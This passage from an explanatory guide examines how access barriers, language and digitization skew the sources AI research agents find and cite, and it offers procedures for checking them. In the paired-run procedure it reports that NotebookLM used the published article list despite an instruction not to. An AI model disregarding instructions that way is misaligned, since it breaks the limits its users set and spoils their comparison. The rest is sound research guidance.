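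The paired runs give better evidence about the cause. With the login, the share of articles from 2000 to 2019 that Codex could open rose from 37% to 86%, and Claude Code's share rose from 9% to 82%. Codex also did better on those years with the login than on the years since 2020. Barriers to access, whether paywalls or blocks, therefore seem to account for most of the gap in the 2000 to 2019 articles.

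Access may not be the only cause, however. In another part of the study, three tools received all 102 articles as PDFs and wrote a synthesis. NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, still cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Claude Code cited a larger share of articles the newer they were, and Codex leaned towards older ones. Someone who solves the access problem should therefore also check the publication years of the articles the report cites.

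### How far agents lean on free articles

Wingfield and Wingfield (2025), in *The hidden cost of open access*, argue that AI systems depend almost entirely on open access literature and so leave out or understate findings in subscription journals, even central ones. They expect this bias to reinforce itself, because researchers who use AI will cite the articles it shows them, and paywalled articles will lose influence.

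They also think that researchers who cannot pay for open access would become less visible to AI. Publishing an open access article in a leading international journal often costs 40,000 to 60,000 rand, while South Africa's full-cost bursary for a PhD student is 175,000 rand a year.

Their article is a commentary and contains no test. The Spanish plume results support its premise that access limits what agents find, but they do not show that paywalled articles reach different conclusions from open ones. Authors can also make their work visible by posting a free copy of the accepted manuscript, which many journals allow.

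An informal comparison from August 2025 illustrates both points. Wheeler's *Deep research and open access* compares three products on questions about policing. Gemini cited 77 sources on stress among police officers. Wheeler classed 39 as open peer-reviewed articles, 23 as open reports, 5 as web pages, and 10 as peer-reviewed articles of which Gemini had probably seen only the abstract. About 80% of the peer-reviewed articles were therefore open. Almost none of the sources came from major criminology journals, but Wheeler did not know the topic well enough to say whether those journals had published on it.

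ChatGPT used 32 web links for a report on gunshot detection systems. Three led to the personal website of Eric Piza, who posts his peer-reviewed work there, and only two led to the National Institute of Justice, the US government's criminal justice research agency. Wheeler concluded that authors should post free copies of their articles, preferably as web pages rather than PDFs.

Jacques et al. also tested deep-research tools from three companies on criminology. Some produced plausible reports with unreliable citations, and others wrote structured reviews that drew mostly on free-to-read articles and reports.

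Whether 80% is high depends on how much of the literature is free. IntuitionLabs' *Full-Text Access* (2026) cites publishing-industry figures for journals and other publications in Scopus. In 2023, 52% of the publications were available only by subscription, up from 49% in 2019. About 38% had appeared in fully open access journals, and about 5% were free because authors had posted a copy.

These averages hide large differences between fields. Physicists and machine learning researchers routinely post their papers on arXiv, while in fields without that habit, free access depends more on journals' fees and policies. The share of free articles on a topic is easy to measure because OpenAlex marks which works have a free version. Suppose OpenAlex lists 200 articles on a topic and marks 80 (40%) as free. If 22 of the 25 articles an agent cites (88%) are free, its report draws disproportionately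 on free literature. If 85% of the topic's articles were free, citing 22 free articles out of 25 would be expected.

### Why publishers limit automated access

The commercial motives suggested for removing abstracts, such as protecting subscription revenue, apply to full texts too. Publishers also pay to serve pages to agents and get few readers in return. According to the abstract of *We need to rein in AI’s gatekeeping of science*, AI platforms collect thousands of pages for every visitor they send back.

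Licensing academic text for AI could also be worth 5 to 10 billion dollars a year by 2030, according to an estimate cited by IntuitionLabs.

These motives are better reasons to block paywalled articles than free ones. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code from articles that anyone could read in a browser. The most likely explanation is that a filter covers the whole site, including free articles.

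Contracts can add limits that a log will not show, as some library licences forbid users to develop or train AI tools with the subscribed content. Having an agent read an article differs from training a model on it, but the wording of licences varies, so it is worth asking the library first. European law protects text mining for scientific research, but the United States has no such general exception, so researchers there depend on the licence or on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

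### Lawful ways past the barriers

**Running the agent inside a subscription.** A coding agent can use a browser in which the user has signed in to a library, as in the Manchester runs. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer propose that agents first look for a free copy, then go through the library's proxy (a server that gives members access to publishers' sites), then use licensed programming interfaces. If access still fails, the agent should stop or flag the gap for a person. Elsevier offers a licensed interface through which researchers at subscribing institutions can download full texts for non-commercial text mining.

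A library subscription gives access only to what the library has bought. Wingfield and Wingfield report that rising costs prevent even well-funded South African universities from guaranteeing complete coverage of a discipline. People outside universities often have no such access. The same agent may produce different reports when run through different libraries, so anyone who publishes a report should name the library.

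If the licence permits it, a person can download articles through a library and give them to the agent. The agent then doesn't have to visit the publisher's site, so it avoids refusals as well as paywalls. The three tools that received all 102 plume articles as PDFs each produced a table with an entry for every article.

Uploading only helps with articles the person already knows about, and any bias in that selection carries over to the agent. The agent can also misjudge an article it has read. The three tools recognized all 18 substantial articles, but also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

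Some companies sell agents that search texts they have permission to use. Elsevier describes its own agent, LeapSpace, in *How deep is your deep research?*. In October 2026, LeapSpace held more than 25 million full texts and more than 107 million Scopus records, so it has only an abstract or less for most of the literature. A report may cite either kind of source, and a reader should check whether an important claim rests on a full text or only on an abstract or record.

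More than 13 million of the full texts are Elsevier's. The company says that its ranking does not favour any publisher, but even a neutral ranking will draw heavily on Elsevier's articles when a question requires full text. Most of the texts also date from 2000 onwards, while three of the four articles that Schultz's team considered essential to the Spanish plume are older. Because the collection consists of peer-reviewed work, it will contain few of the government reports and theses that matter for many policy questions.

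### The paired run as a procedure

Anyone with a library login and an agent that can use it can repeat the Manchester comparison on their own topic. Al Kalbani and colleagues could not distinguish paywalls from blocks, but the manual check in step 5 does.

1. Write one prompt and keep the model, settings and databases the same throughout. Require the agent to name every relevant document with its DOI or address, and to state whether it opened the document, failed to open it or did not try.
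2. Clear the browser's cookies, sign out of every library and publisher account, and run the agent. Then sign in and run it again, preferably on the same day.
3. Run each version at least twice. The difference between two identical runs shows how much the results vary by chance.
4. Match the lists by DOI and then by title. Check a sample of the documents that the agent claims to have opened against the log, and look for abstract pages among them.
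5. Take the documents that appear only with the login and open each address in an ordinary browser without signing in. If the full article appears, the site had probably refused the agent. If the page asks for payment, the barrier was a paywall.
6. Count the gains by publisher and by period, to see where a reader without the login would have the largest gaps.
7. Search the log for earlier reviews of the topic and their datasets. NotebookLM also ran a search for the plume articles, but the researchers excluded it because it had used the published list of the 102 articles, despite an instruction not to.

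Suppose a charity wants to know whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. Its agent names 40 studies without a login and 65 with one. The lists share 36 studies, so the run with a login adds 29 and drops 4. Two runs without a login differed by 5 studies, so chance could explain the 4 dropped studies but is unlikely to explain the 29 added ones.

A staff member opens the 29 in a signed-out browser. Nine appear in full, and the other 20 are behind a paywall. Even after the charity's access to the library ends, it can download the nine and upload them to the agent. It will need the library for the other 20, unless their authors have posted free copies.

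## Searching in more than one language

A login gives an agent access only to the articles its search finds, and a search finds mostly documents in the language of its queries. Even when an agent has documents in several languages, its model cites those in some languages more readily than others. An agent with full access can therefore still write a report that relies almost entirely on English sources.

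### Questions that need several languages

*COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether agents switch languages when the evidence requires it. Its 200 tasks are built from Wikidata, a public database of facts in which an item may have a name in only a few languages. In one task, the agent has to find which country a town is in, given that the town has a church named after the archangel Gabriel and that a certain monk comes from a village in the town's territory. In the data, the church's name appears only in French and the monk's, Iguman Antonije, only in Serbian. An agent that searches in both languages can work out that the town is Čelinac, in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

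French and Serbian are this task's "minimum language cover", the smallest set of languages such that every hidden item has a name in at least one of them. Formally, if R is the set of hidden items and Λ(v) is the set of languages that have a name for item v, the minimum cover is the smallest set L for which L ∩ Λ(v) is non-empty for every v in R. Of the 200 tasks, 161 need two languages and 39 need three or more.

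Ten models, all using Google search, answered between 33.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 69.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the questions correctly. The researchers then checked the logs of the failed runs. They counted a language as entered if the agent had written a query or opened a page in it.

| What the agent did | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the language of the prompt or in English | 5.8% |
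| Switched, but only to languages that did not help | 22.2% |
| Entered some of the required languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Entered all of them but did not find all the evidence | 32.3% |
| Came across the answer but still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

About two thirds of the wrong answers came from runs that never covered all the required languages, although few of these agents stuck to one language. On a task that required Dutch and Ukrainian, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 36 queries in Ukrainian and opened 31 Ukrainian pages but never tried Dutch.

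The missing language may not have caused all of these failures. Zeng and colleagues' failure rates for each stage imply that about 72% of the correct runs had not completed the set of required languages either. Some of those agents may have known the answer already or found it on a page in another language. The log analysis identifies a page's language only from its address, so it can also miss pages that an agent did read. The share of queries in the required languages is more informative. It was 25.0% in the median correct run and 13.7% in the median failed run.

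The researchers designed the tasks to require several languages and discarded any whose answer turned up in a single-language search, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary question needs more than one language. A missing language is also harder to notice in a synthesis than in these tasks, where an agent that misses the Serbian evidence gives a wrong answer that a grader can mark. If it misses the Serbian studies on a policy question, it can still fill a report with English ones.

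Translating the prompt is not enough to solve the problem. Each task also had a version in a language that names one of its hidden items, and accuracy barely changed with that version. Only 13.5% of its errors came from an incomplete set of languages, compared with about 51% for the English and Chinese versions. But agents strayed into unhelpful languages in 34.3% of its errors, compared with 14.4% for English and 16.7% for Chinese.

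In another task, a search in one language supplied the terms for a search in the next. The question asked for the present name of the settlement from which a Soviet labour camp was run, and identified the camp only as the place where a veterinarian and former mayor had died. Chinese and English queries returned other camps. A Latvian query about the veterinarian, Teodors Ermansons, returned the camp's name, Vyatlag. A Russian query about Vyatlag then showed that its administration had moved to a settlement now called Lesnoy. Only 9 of 30 runs answered correctly.

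### How well search tools cross languages

Meaning-based search can match an English query to a document in another language. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for AI agents. They took 830 English questions with a fixed collection of documents and used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence for most of the questions into one of 11 other languages.

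The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a strong multilingual search tool, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when the evidence was in English and 42.3% when it had been translated from English. The share of the evidence its searches found fell from 72.8% to 53.8%. With a keyword search tool, which relies on words shared by the query and the document, that share fell from 51.1% to 18.5%.

The loss depended on the language. A smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered 42.9% of the questions whose evidence stayed in English, 27.5% of those with German evidence, 15.7% with Chinese and 4.3% with Japanese. Each language had about 70 questions and the researchers ran each test once, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

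The researchers also gave three of the agents all the evidence. These agents answered 90% to 95% of the questions with the English documents and 78% to 89% with the translated ones. They could read most of the foreign-language documents, so their main difficulty was finding them.

Some systems translate every query into English before they search. This improves scores on standard tests, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, attribute much of the gain to the language of the passages that contain the answers. In the collection they studied, English Wikipedia contained the relevant passage for 73% of the questions, and none of six other language editions contained it for more than 1.4%, which favors English queries.

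After statistical adjustment for the location of the answers and similar factors, the search tools tended to favour documents in the language of the query. This was their strongest preference for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries, but they still slightly favoured English documents for French, Italian and Spanish queries. An agent looking for Chinese studies should therefore search in Chinese rather than rely on an English query or a multilingual search tool.

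### Chatbots on the news and on mental health

Two audits have tested how commercial products answer questions in other languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was based on a BBC News article published that day in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish, and was written in the same language as the article.

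Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. The exception was Anadolu, the Turkish news agency. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of the citations, and RBC, the leading Russian outlet, received 2.2%. These shares are small because the citations were spread over many sites, so English sites could lead the list without receiving most of the citations.

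The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for each of the other languages. In one case, a Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered 10–12%, a figure from English shipping reports with a different scope and period. An agent writing a synthesis could make the same substitution and cite a genuine source for it.

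Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 percentage points of English, so the Hindi result does not extend to every language. Part of the Hindi gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may rank English pages higher. The BBC also restricts automated access, which pushes some chatbots towards other outlets.

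In the other audit, *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three questions about mental health in seven languages. Answers to the English questions cited an average of 12.3 sources, while answers in the other languages cited 9.2. The lowest average was 7.1, for Twi, a language of Ghana. ChatGPT gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers.

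Only 11.3% of the citations in Spanish answers led to websites with the national domain of a Spanish-speaking country. Counting Spanish pages on other sites raised the share to 46.2%, but many of those added pages were Spanish versions of US government pages. Such pages help a Spanish-speaking reader but add little to a synthesis that already uses the English originals. Someone checking an agent's foreign-language sources should look at who produced them as well as their language. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three questions per language and all the annotators worked from the United States.

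### Which documents the model cites

A report may not use a foreign-language document even when the search finds it. To isolate the effect of language, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, changed the language of documents while keeping their content the same. They started from 270 English questions, each with several relevant English documents, and had a model write short reports citing those documents. They kept 792 statements after checking that the cited documents supported them.

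They then gave a model the question, the documents and one statement, and checked whether it cited the correct document's number. In one condition, all the documents were in English. In the others, they translated the correct document into another language with Google Translate and left the rest in English. The table shows how often each of six models cited the correct document. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

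| Model | Size | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 67.4% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 62.6% | 51.9% | 49.2% | 30.4% |
| Aya 23 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 83.0% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 86.2% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 85.9% | 76.0% | 74.1% | 67.3% |

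Every model cited most accurately when the document was in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Larger models were more accurate overall, but even the largest lost 8 to 19 points, depending on the language.

A lower score could mean that a model understands Swahili poorly rather than that it prefers English. Two further tests suggest that poor understanding doesn't fully explain the lower scores. In one, the researchers also translated the question, and the models usually did best when the correct document was in the same language. In the other, each model saw one relevant and one irrelevant document. Its accuracy fell when only the irrelevant document was in English and rose when only the relevant one was. Human scholars also tend to cite work in the language they write in.

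All six models are open and date from 2024 and 2025. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included newer and larger models such as GPT-5.5. Each model received an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, then answered a question about a fact more recent than its training. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the five larger models found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the article's language. The three small models, with 8 billion parameters each, did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

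The result changed when the articles disagreed. After the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. The pattern held when the researchers reversed the roles of the two articles. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's version for 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of the same questions in the other language.

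These articles gave the models no reason to trust one version over another. Real studies differ in size and method, which could give an agent a reason to choose. Even so, an agent prompted in English may accept the English studies' findings when Chinese studies disagree, and the reader may never learn of the disagreement.

### A language search plan

These results suggest a plan with six steps:

1. **List the languages.** Ask where the policy, disease or industry in question is found and who would write about it. For traditional Chinese medicine the answer is obvious. In reviews of its use for coronary artery disease, 96.64% of the eligible trials came from Chinese databases, according to *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine Must Search Chinese Databases*. Human reviewers often choose the languages they happen to speak, as the team behind *Systematic review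 of the correlates of outdoor play and time among children* mostly did. An agent has less reason to.
2. **Find the local terms.** A literal translation of an English query may produce words that no researcher in that country uses. Have the agent read a few abstracts in the language, collect the terms their authors use, and search for each of them. In the outdoor play review, co-authors wrote the search terms in Chinese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, starting from the English version.
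3. **Search national databases.** General indexes can be thin here, as OpenAlex is for Chinese journals. The table below lists some places to start.
4. **Carry names across languages.** When a document in one language gives the name of a programme, place or author, search for that name in the others, as in the Vyatlag example.
5. **Log every query by language.** Record the database, the number of results and the country from which the search ran. Also record whether the search covered titles, abstracts or full texts. *Organized crime groups*, a review of why people join such groups, sets this out in a table for English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
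6. **Compare what the agent found with what it cited.** Count the documents in each language that the agent found, opened and cited. Ask for a reason for each one that it opened and left out, and for a list of the points on which sources in different languages disagree.

| Language | Databases |
|---|---|
| Chinese | CNKI, Wanfang, VIP |
| Japanese | CiNii, J-STAGE, Ichushi-Web (medicine) |
| Korean | RISS, KISS |
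| Spanish and Portuguese | SciELO, LILACS (health), Latindex |

Some fields have longer lists of databases. *Barriers and enablers to research in traditional, complementary and integrative medicine* names 37 and gives the language of each.

When the agent can't access a language's databases, or no one can check the results, the report should name what it left out. *Botanical drug preparations and related East Asian medicine interventions*, a review limited to English, names the Chinese and Korean databases it did not search and warns that it may have missed eligible reviews.

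### What machine translation adds and where it fails

Machine translation makes this plan affordable and is now generally good. Lu and colleagues asked experts to rate 200 of their translated documents in each of 11 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores for accuracy, fluency and completeness exceeded 4 in every language.

In the same experiment, when the three agents were given all the evidence, they scored 4 to 13 points lower if the documents were in other languages, and translation errors may account for some of that loss. When they had to find the translated documents themselves, they answered only 12% to 18% of the questions correctly. Leaving out foreign studies for fear of translation errors is therefore probably worse for a reader than the errors themselves.

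A translation system with a high average score can still make serious mistakes, and their effect depends on where they occur. A badly translated query misses some results, though searching with other synonyms may recover them. A badly translated abstract can lead the agent to reject a relevant study. An error in translating a results table, such as a dropped "not" or a wrong unit, can put a false finding into the report.

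*Risk factors for the development of autism spectrum disorder in children*, a 2017 plan for a review of autism in children with a rare genetic disease, proposed screening abstracts with Google Translate and finding human translators for the included papers. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, so a person no longer needs to translate whole papers. It is still worth having someone who reads the language check the passages on which a conclusion depends. The agent should quote these passages in the original beside its translation.

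Translating all the documents into one language before the agent writes could also reduce the model's tendency to favor those in the prompt's language, since it could no longer distinguish them by language. The agent should record each document's original language, because the sixth step requires it.

### The plan applied to one question

Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether early closing times for private tutoring schools reduce what families spend on tutoring. Seoul makes them close at 10 p.m., and China heavily restricted the industry in 2021, so the ministry lists English, Korean and Chinese as search languages. It adds Japanese because researchers in Japan may have compared the neighbouring countries.

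A literal Chinese translation of "private tutoring", 私人辅导, suggests lessons for a single pupil. From a few abstracts, the agent learns that Chinese researchers write about 校外培训 ("off-campus training") and 课外补习 ("extra lessons outside class"), and that people call the 2021 policy 双减 ("double reduction"). Korean researchers use 사교육 ("private education") for the whole market and 학원 (*hagwon*) for the schools. The agent searches for all of these terms, and its log gives the following counts:

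| Language | Databases | Queries | Relevant documents found | Opened | Cited in the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | OpenAlex, ERIC (education) | 14 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| Chinese | CNKI, Wanfang | 18 | 31 | 19 | 4 |
| Korean | RISS, KISS | 12 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| Japanese | CiNii | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agent found more Chinese documents than English ones. It could not open 12 of the Chinese ones because CNKI required an account, but the ministry's library can probably get them. The last column is more worrying, because the draft cites 80% of the English documents the agent opened but only 21% of the Chinese and 23% of the Korean ones.

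The ministry asks for a reason for each of the 25 Chinese and Korean documents that the agent opened but did not cite. Nine report studies that the draft already cites in an English version, and six contain no data. The agent has no good reason for omitting the other ten, so it adds them.

Two of the ten, both Korean, seem to contradict the draft. They report that spending rose after the closing times came in, while the English articles report that it fell. An official who reads Korean checks the original tables and finds that they give average spending among pupils who take lessons, a qualification the agent's translation had dropped. The English articles give the average for all pupils, including those who take none. If the families who spent least stopped paying for lessons, average spending could rise among the pupils still taking them while falling among all pupils.

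## Finding sources that are not digitized or that machines cannot read

The official in the tutoring example could check the Korean tables because someone had put the studies online. Most archival records, and many older books, reports and newspapers, exist only on paper or microfilm, so a login or a translation doesn't help. Others are online only as page images that text-recognition software has read badly or not at all, like the older issues of *Weather* in the "Spanish plume" test. In either case, the agent's log shows nothing wrong, because it doesn't record the documents a search missed.

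### How much is online, and who chooses

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps the equivalent of more than 13 billion pages. In April 2024 its digital catalogue held about 275 million of them, or 2%, according to Federal Times' *Ready set scan National Archives to digitize 500m records by 2026* (2024). NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets targets of 500 million pages online by the end of September 2026 (about 4% of the holdings) and 750 million by 2030 (about 6%).

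Descriptions have gone online much faster than documents. According to NARA's *Open Government Plan 6.0*, its catalogue describes over 95% of its holdings, so an agent can often learn that a series of records exists without being able to read it. Smaller archives may lack even the description. In The National Archives' *UK Archives Sector Survey 2025*, 330 archive services had on average fully catalogued 55% of their collections, put the full catalogue online for 41%, and had no list at all for 21%. Perhaps 10 to 20% of the UK's services answered, and accredited ones answered more often, so the true cataloguing rates may be lower.

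Newspapers are better digitized. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial database built on the British Library's collection, has over 92 million pages, according to *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025). That is still less than 20% of the library's newspapers.

Much of what goes online depends on funding. Institutions must pay not only to scan items but also to describe them and maintain the files. Of the UK services that gave a budget, 31% had less than £10,000 a year, and half of all the services had no digital preservation system. Well-funded institutions in rich countries therefore put more online than others. Copyright also affects what gets digitized. The number of digitized British titles falls more sharply after 1900 than the number published, and Beelen and colleagues suspect that tighter copyright on later issues is the reason.

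Libraries microfilmed brittle and popular material decades ago, and because film is cheap to scan, a selection made in the 1980s can still determine what is online today. NARA gives priority for digitization to records of high public interest and to those that presidents or Congress want released. When a library works with a company, the company may choose what to scan, probably with sales in mind.

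### What happens to a scanned page

Optical character recognition software estimates each letter in a scan. The database searches the resulting text but shows the reader the scanned image. If the software reads "Roosevelt" as "Roofevelt", a search for the name misses it, even though the page looks correct on screen.

Small error rates do a lot of damage. Suppose the software reads each character correctly with probability c, and errors fall independently. A word of n letters then survives with probability cⁿ:

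| Characters read correctly | 5-letter word | 9-letter word | Two-word phrase of 14 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| 98% | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 95% | 77% | 63% | 49% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 23% |

Text-recognition errors cluster on faded or crooked pages, so a search may find nearly everything in one year of a newspaper and very little in the next.

How accurately software reads printed text in the Latin alphabet depends mostly on the text's age and print quality. Printers before about 1800 used a long "s" that software often misreads as an "f". Cheap newspapers are also hard for software to read because of their thin paper, poor ink and narrow columns. Ian Milligan, a historian at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought that newspaper databases from the early 2000s probably had fewer than 90% of their words right.

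These errors can look like historical change. *OCR and its problems*, a guide to working with newspaper data, gives the hypothetical example of a database with twice as many mentions of cheese in the 1850s as in the 1890s. The later papers may just be harder for OCR to read, because of their typeface or because they were scanned from microfilm and the earlier ones from print. The companies that scan newspapers supply a predicted word accuracy for each page, so a researcher with access to the files can check for this problem.

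The errors also differ by a newspaper's politics and price. When Beelen and colleagues listed the words most typical of each kind of Victorian newspaper, misread words were much more common in the lists for Liberal and Neutral papers than for Conservative and Independent ones, and in the lists for cheap papers than for expensive ones. They suspect that paper and ink quality are the cause. *Historians Use Data Science to Mine The Past*, an article by Carolyn Beans excerpted by Price (2025), attributes a similar pattern to typefaces. Because of these errors, a search will tend to miss more of what cheap papers printed.

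### Handwriting, tables, figures and scripts

Until recently, most recognition software could not read handwriting reliably. *Generative AI and History in 2025*, a historian's review of the year, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3.0, released in November 2025. Another historian, Mark Humphries, gave the model a 1758 ledger kept by a merchant in Albany, New York. One line reads "1 loff sugar 145 @1/4 0 19 1". Gemini correctly interpreted "145" as 14 pounds 5 ounces, although the clerk wrote no units. The price is 1 shilling 4 pence (16 pence) a pound, and the total is 19 shillings 1 penny (229 pence). Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds 5 ounces.

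Other historians had similarly good results with Gemini 3.0, and newer models will probably do better. But a model that reasons about what a line should contain can also produce a wrong figure that looks right, or silently correct the clerk's own mistake. Older software tended to print gibberish, which is easier to notice. Any transcribed figure that a conclusion depends on needs to be checked against the image.

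Software can read every number in a table correctly and still attach them to the wrong rows. *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* digitized a printed directory of newspapers and found that its many fonts and intricate layout made recognition significantly worse. The project had to train one model to divide the pages into entries and another to label the parts of each entry. The Gemini test is encouraging here because a ledger is a kind of table, though the test gives no error rate. Where a table has printed totals, the sum of the transcribed column can be checked against them.

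Text recognition software extracts a graph's caption and axis labels but not its data. A model that accepts images can estimate the plotted values, but the agent should mark them as estimates and look for the actual values in an appendix.

The ledger does not show how well machines read other scripts. Arabic letters join and change shape with their position in the word, and several differ only in their dots, so a faded dot can turn one word into another. Numbers run from left to right inside text that runs from right to left, which can scramble a line. Older Chinese and Japanese books use vertical columns and thousands of different characters. In the Luxembourg Centre for Contemporary and Digital History's *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026), the historians Frédéric Clavert and Finola Finn note that most AI tools are Western-centric and that minority languages are not yet well represented.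 Before relying on an agent for such material, it is worth having someone who reads the script transcribe ten random pages and compare them with the agent's transcription.

### How searchable text steers research

Historians noticed how digitization affected their own work long before research agents existed. Lara Putnam's article "The Transnational and the Text-Searchable" (2016) calls the shift to searchable sources the "digitized turn". Archives arrange records by the place and institution that produced them, so researchers used to learn about both while looking for a document. A keyword search takes them straight to the word, wherever it occurs. Putnam argues that this gains breadth but loses context and depth, and the American Historical Association adds that scholars should ask why someone digitized a document. Newspapers make up a large part of the searchable material, so whatever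 they covered becomes "disproportionately visible" (Putnam, quoted in American Historical Association, 2016).

Milligan measured the shift in 2013 by counting how often Canadian history dissertations mentioned particular newspapers. In 1998, before the *Toronto Star* was searchable online, 67 dissertations mentioned it 74 times. In 2010, 69 dissertations mentioned it 753 times. Over the same period, mentions of two undigitized newspapers fell, by 16% for the *Montreal Gazette* and 72% for the *Toronto Telegram*. It is hard to explain these counts by a sudden change in the *Star*'s importance, but they don't show that any dissertation reached a wrong conclusion. Milligan calls scholars who depend on such databases "unwitting digital historians", a phrase that Technology's Stories applies to nearly every historian working today.

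To see how selection had shaped the British Newspaper Archive, Beelen and colleagues compared its 2021 contents with Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers first published in 1846 that lists each paper's price, place and declared politics. About 20% of the directory's titles were in the database, and the share falls almost continuously for papers published after about 1860. For nearly the entire period, the Liberal share of the database was around 10 percentage points higher than the Liberal share of the press as a whole. Independent and Neutral papers were generally underrepresented by about 5 points. The database overrepresents Liberal titles, but the software reads them less accurately, so the net effect on any one search is hard to predict.

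They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share nothing. If p stands for the share of each political label in the database, q for its share in the comparison and m for the average of the two, then:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

A database that is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative scores 0.15 against an even split. How representative an archive appears depends on the comparison. The archive becomes less representative in the 1860s and recovers from 1870 when compared with all the newspapers in the directories, but it improves over the period when compared with equal shares for the main political groups. A database could also match the printed press exactly and still contain very little for working-class readers, because publishers aimed few newspapers at them.

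### AI assistants in archives

Some archives now offer a chatbot that answers questions from their records. The European Parliament's, called Archibot, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, argue that such tools can mislead users in four ways:

- Users may forget that people selected, arranged and copied the documents, and that each step loses something, such as a change of handwriting or a crossed-out passage.
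- They may take the digital files for a comprehensive record. Archibot drew on 75,000 checked files out of 1.5 million (5%), according to a 2024 article, and used at most ten documents for an answer.
- They may imagine that an archive is a tidy, coherent whole. Archibot's page invites them to "Ask the EP Archives".
- They may come to think of history as looking up an answer, when historians have to weigh sources that conflict.

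The evidence for this is mostly conceptual. Finn and Khosrowi quote a LinkedIn user who welcomed Archibot as history without filters or opinions, but they did not test users, so nobody knows how common the misunderstanding is. They concede that many people misunderstood archives before chatbots arrived, but argue that the assistants are harder to question than a human expert and, for now, more prone to error, while the marketing encourages trust. They recommend that archives state how many documents an assistant uses and call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. A research agent that consults such an assistant has the same limits, and its report should also state how many documents the assistant uses.

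Finn and Khosrowi also see benefits. An assistant can bring together documents that share a theme but no keyword. Digitization lets people read records in distant archives that they could never have afforded to visit for weeks. Transcription by AI may widen access further. Online collections have favoured typed documents partly because handwriting was expensive to transcribe. *Generative AI and History in 2025* predicts that cheap transcription will open a new era for archives. Letters, ledgers and court books that only a trained reader could use would become searchable.

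AI transcription clearly helps people who would otherwise have read none of the material, but it works only on pages that someone has photographed, which at NARA means a few in every hundred. Better transcription also makes the searchable part of an archive more useful, so researchers may neglect the rest even more.

### A procedure

1. **List what should exist without using the database.** Printed bibliographies and directories do this for publications, and finding aids, the inventories that describe an archive's boxes, do it for records. Some finding aids are themselves offline. The National Archives of Ireland, for instance, sends readers to paper lists and card indexes for some older material.
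2. **Compare the list with the database**, title by title and year by year. Note the date, because the contents change. Beelen and colleagues found that early digitization favoured openly political newspapers and later phases did so less.
3. **Search for a word known to be on a page.** President Roosevelt gave a well-known speech in Kingston, Ontario, in August 1938. When Milligan searched the digitized *Toronto Star* for it in 2021, nothing came up, because the database lacked the entire month.
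4. **Sample the scans.** Pick pages at random, read them by eye, and check whether a search finds the words on them.
5. **Ask a specialist what exists only on paper.** Archivists know about unlisted collections, and historians may have photographs. In Milligan's 2019 survey of 253 historians in Canada, 95% used digital cameras in archives.
6. **Order copies.** The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes a service for British military records, most of which are on paper. Since February 2026 anyone can request the key documents from an eligible army or air force record for £42.25. An agent can find the form, but a person has to pay.

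### The procedure applied to a newspaper collection

In a hypothetical case, a health agency asks an agent how newspapers in one English county treated compulsory smallpox vaccination between 1870 and 1890. The agent searches a digitized collection for "vaccination" and reports that the county's press opposed compulsion and rarely mentioned the prosecution of parents who refused.

A historian at the agency opens the press directory for 1880. It lists 40 newspapers in the county, and the database has ten:

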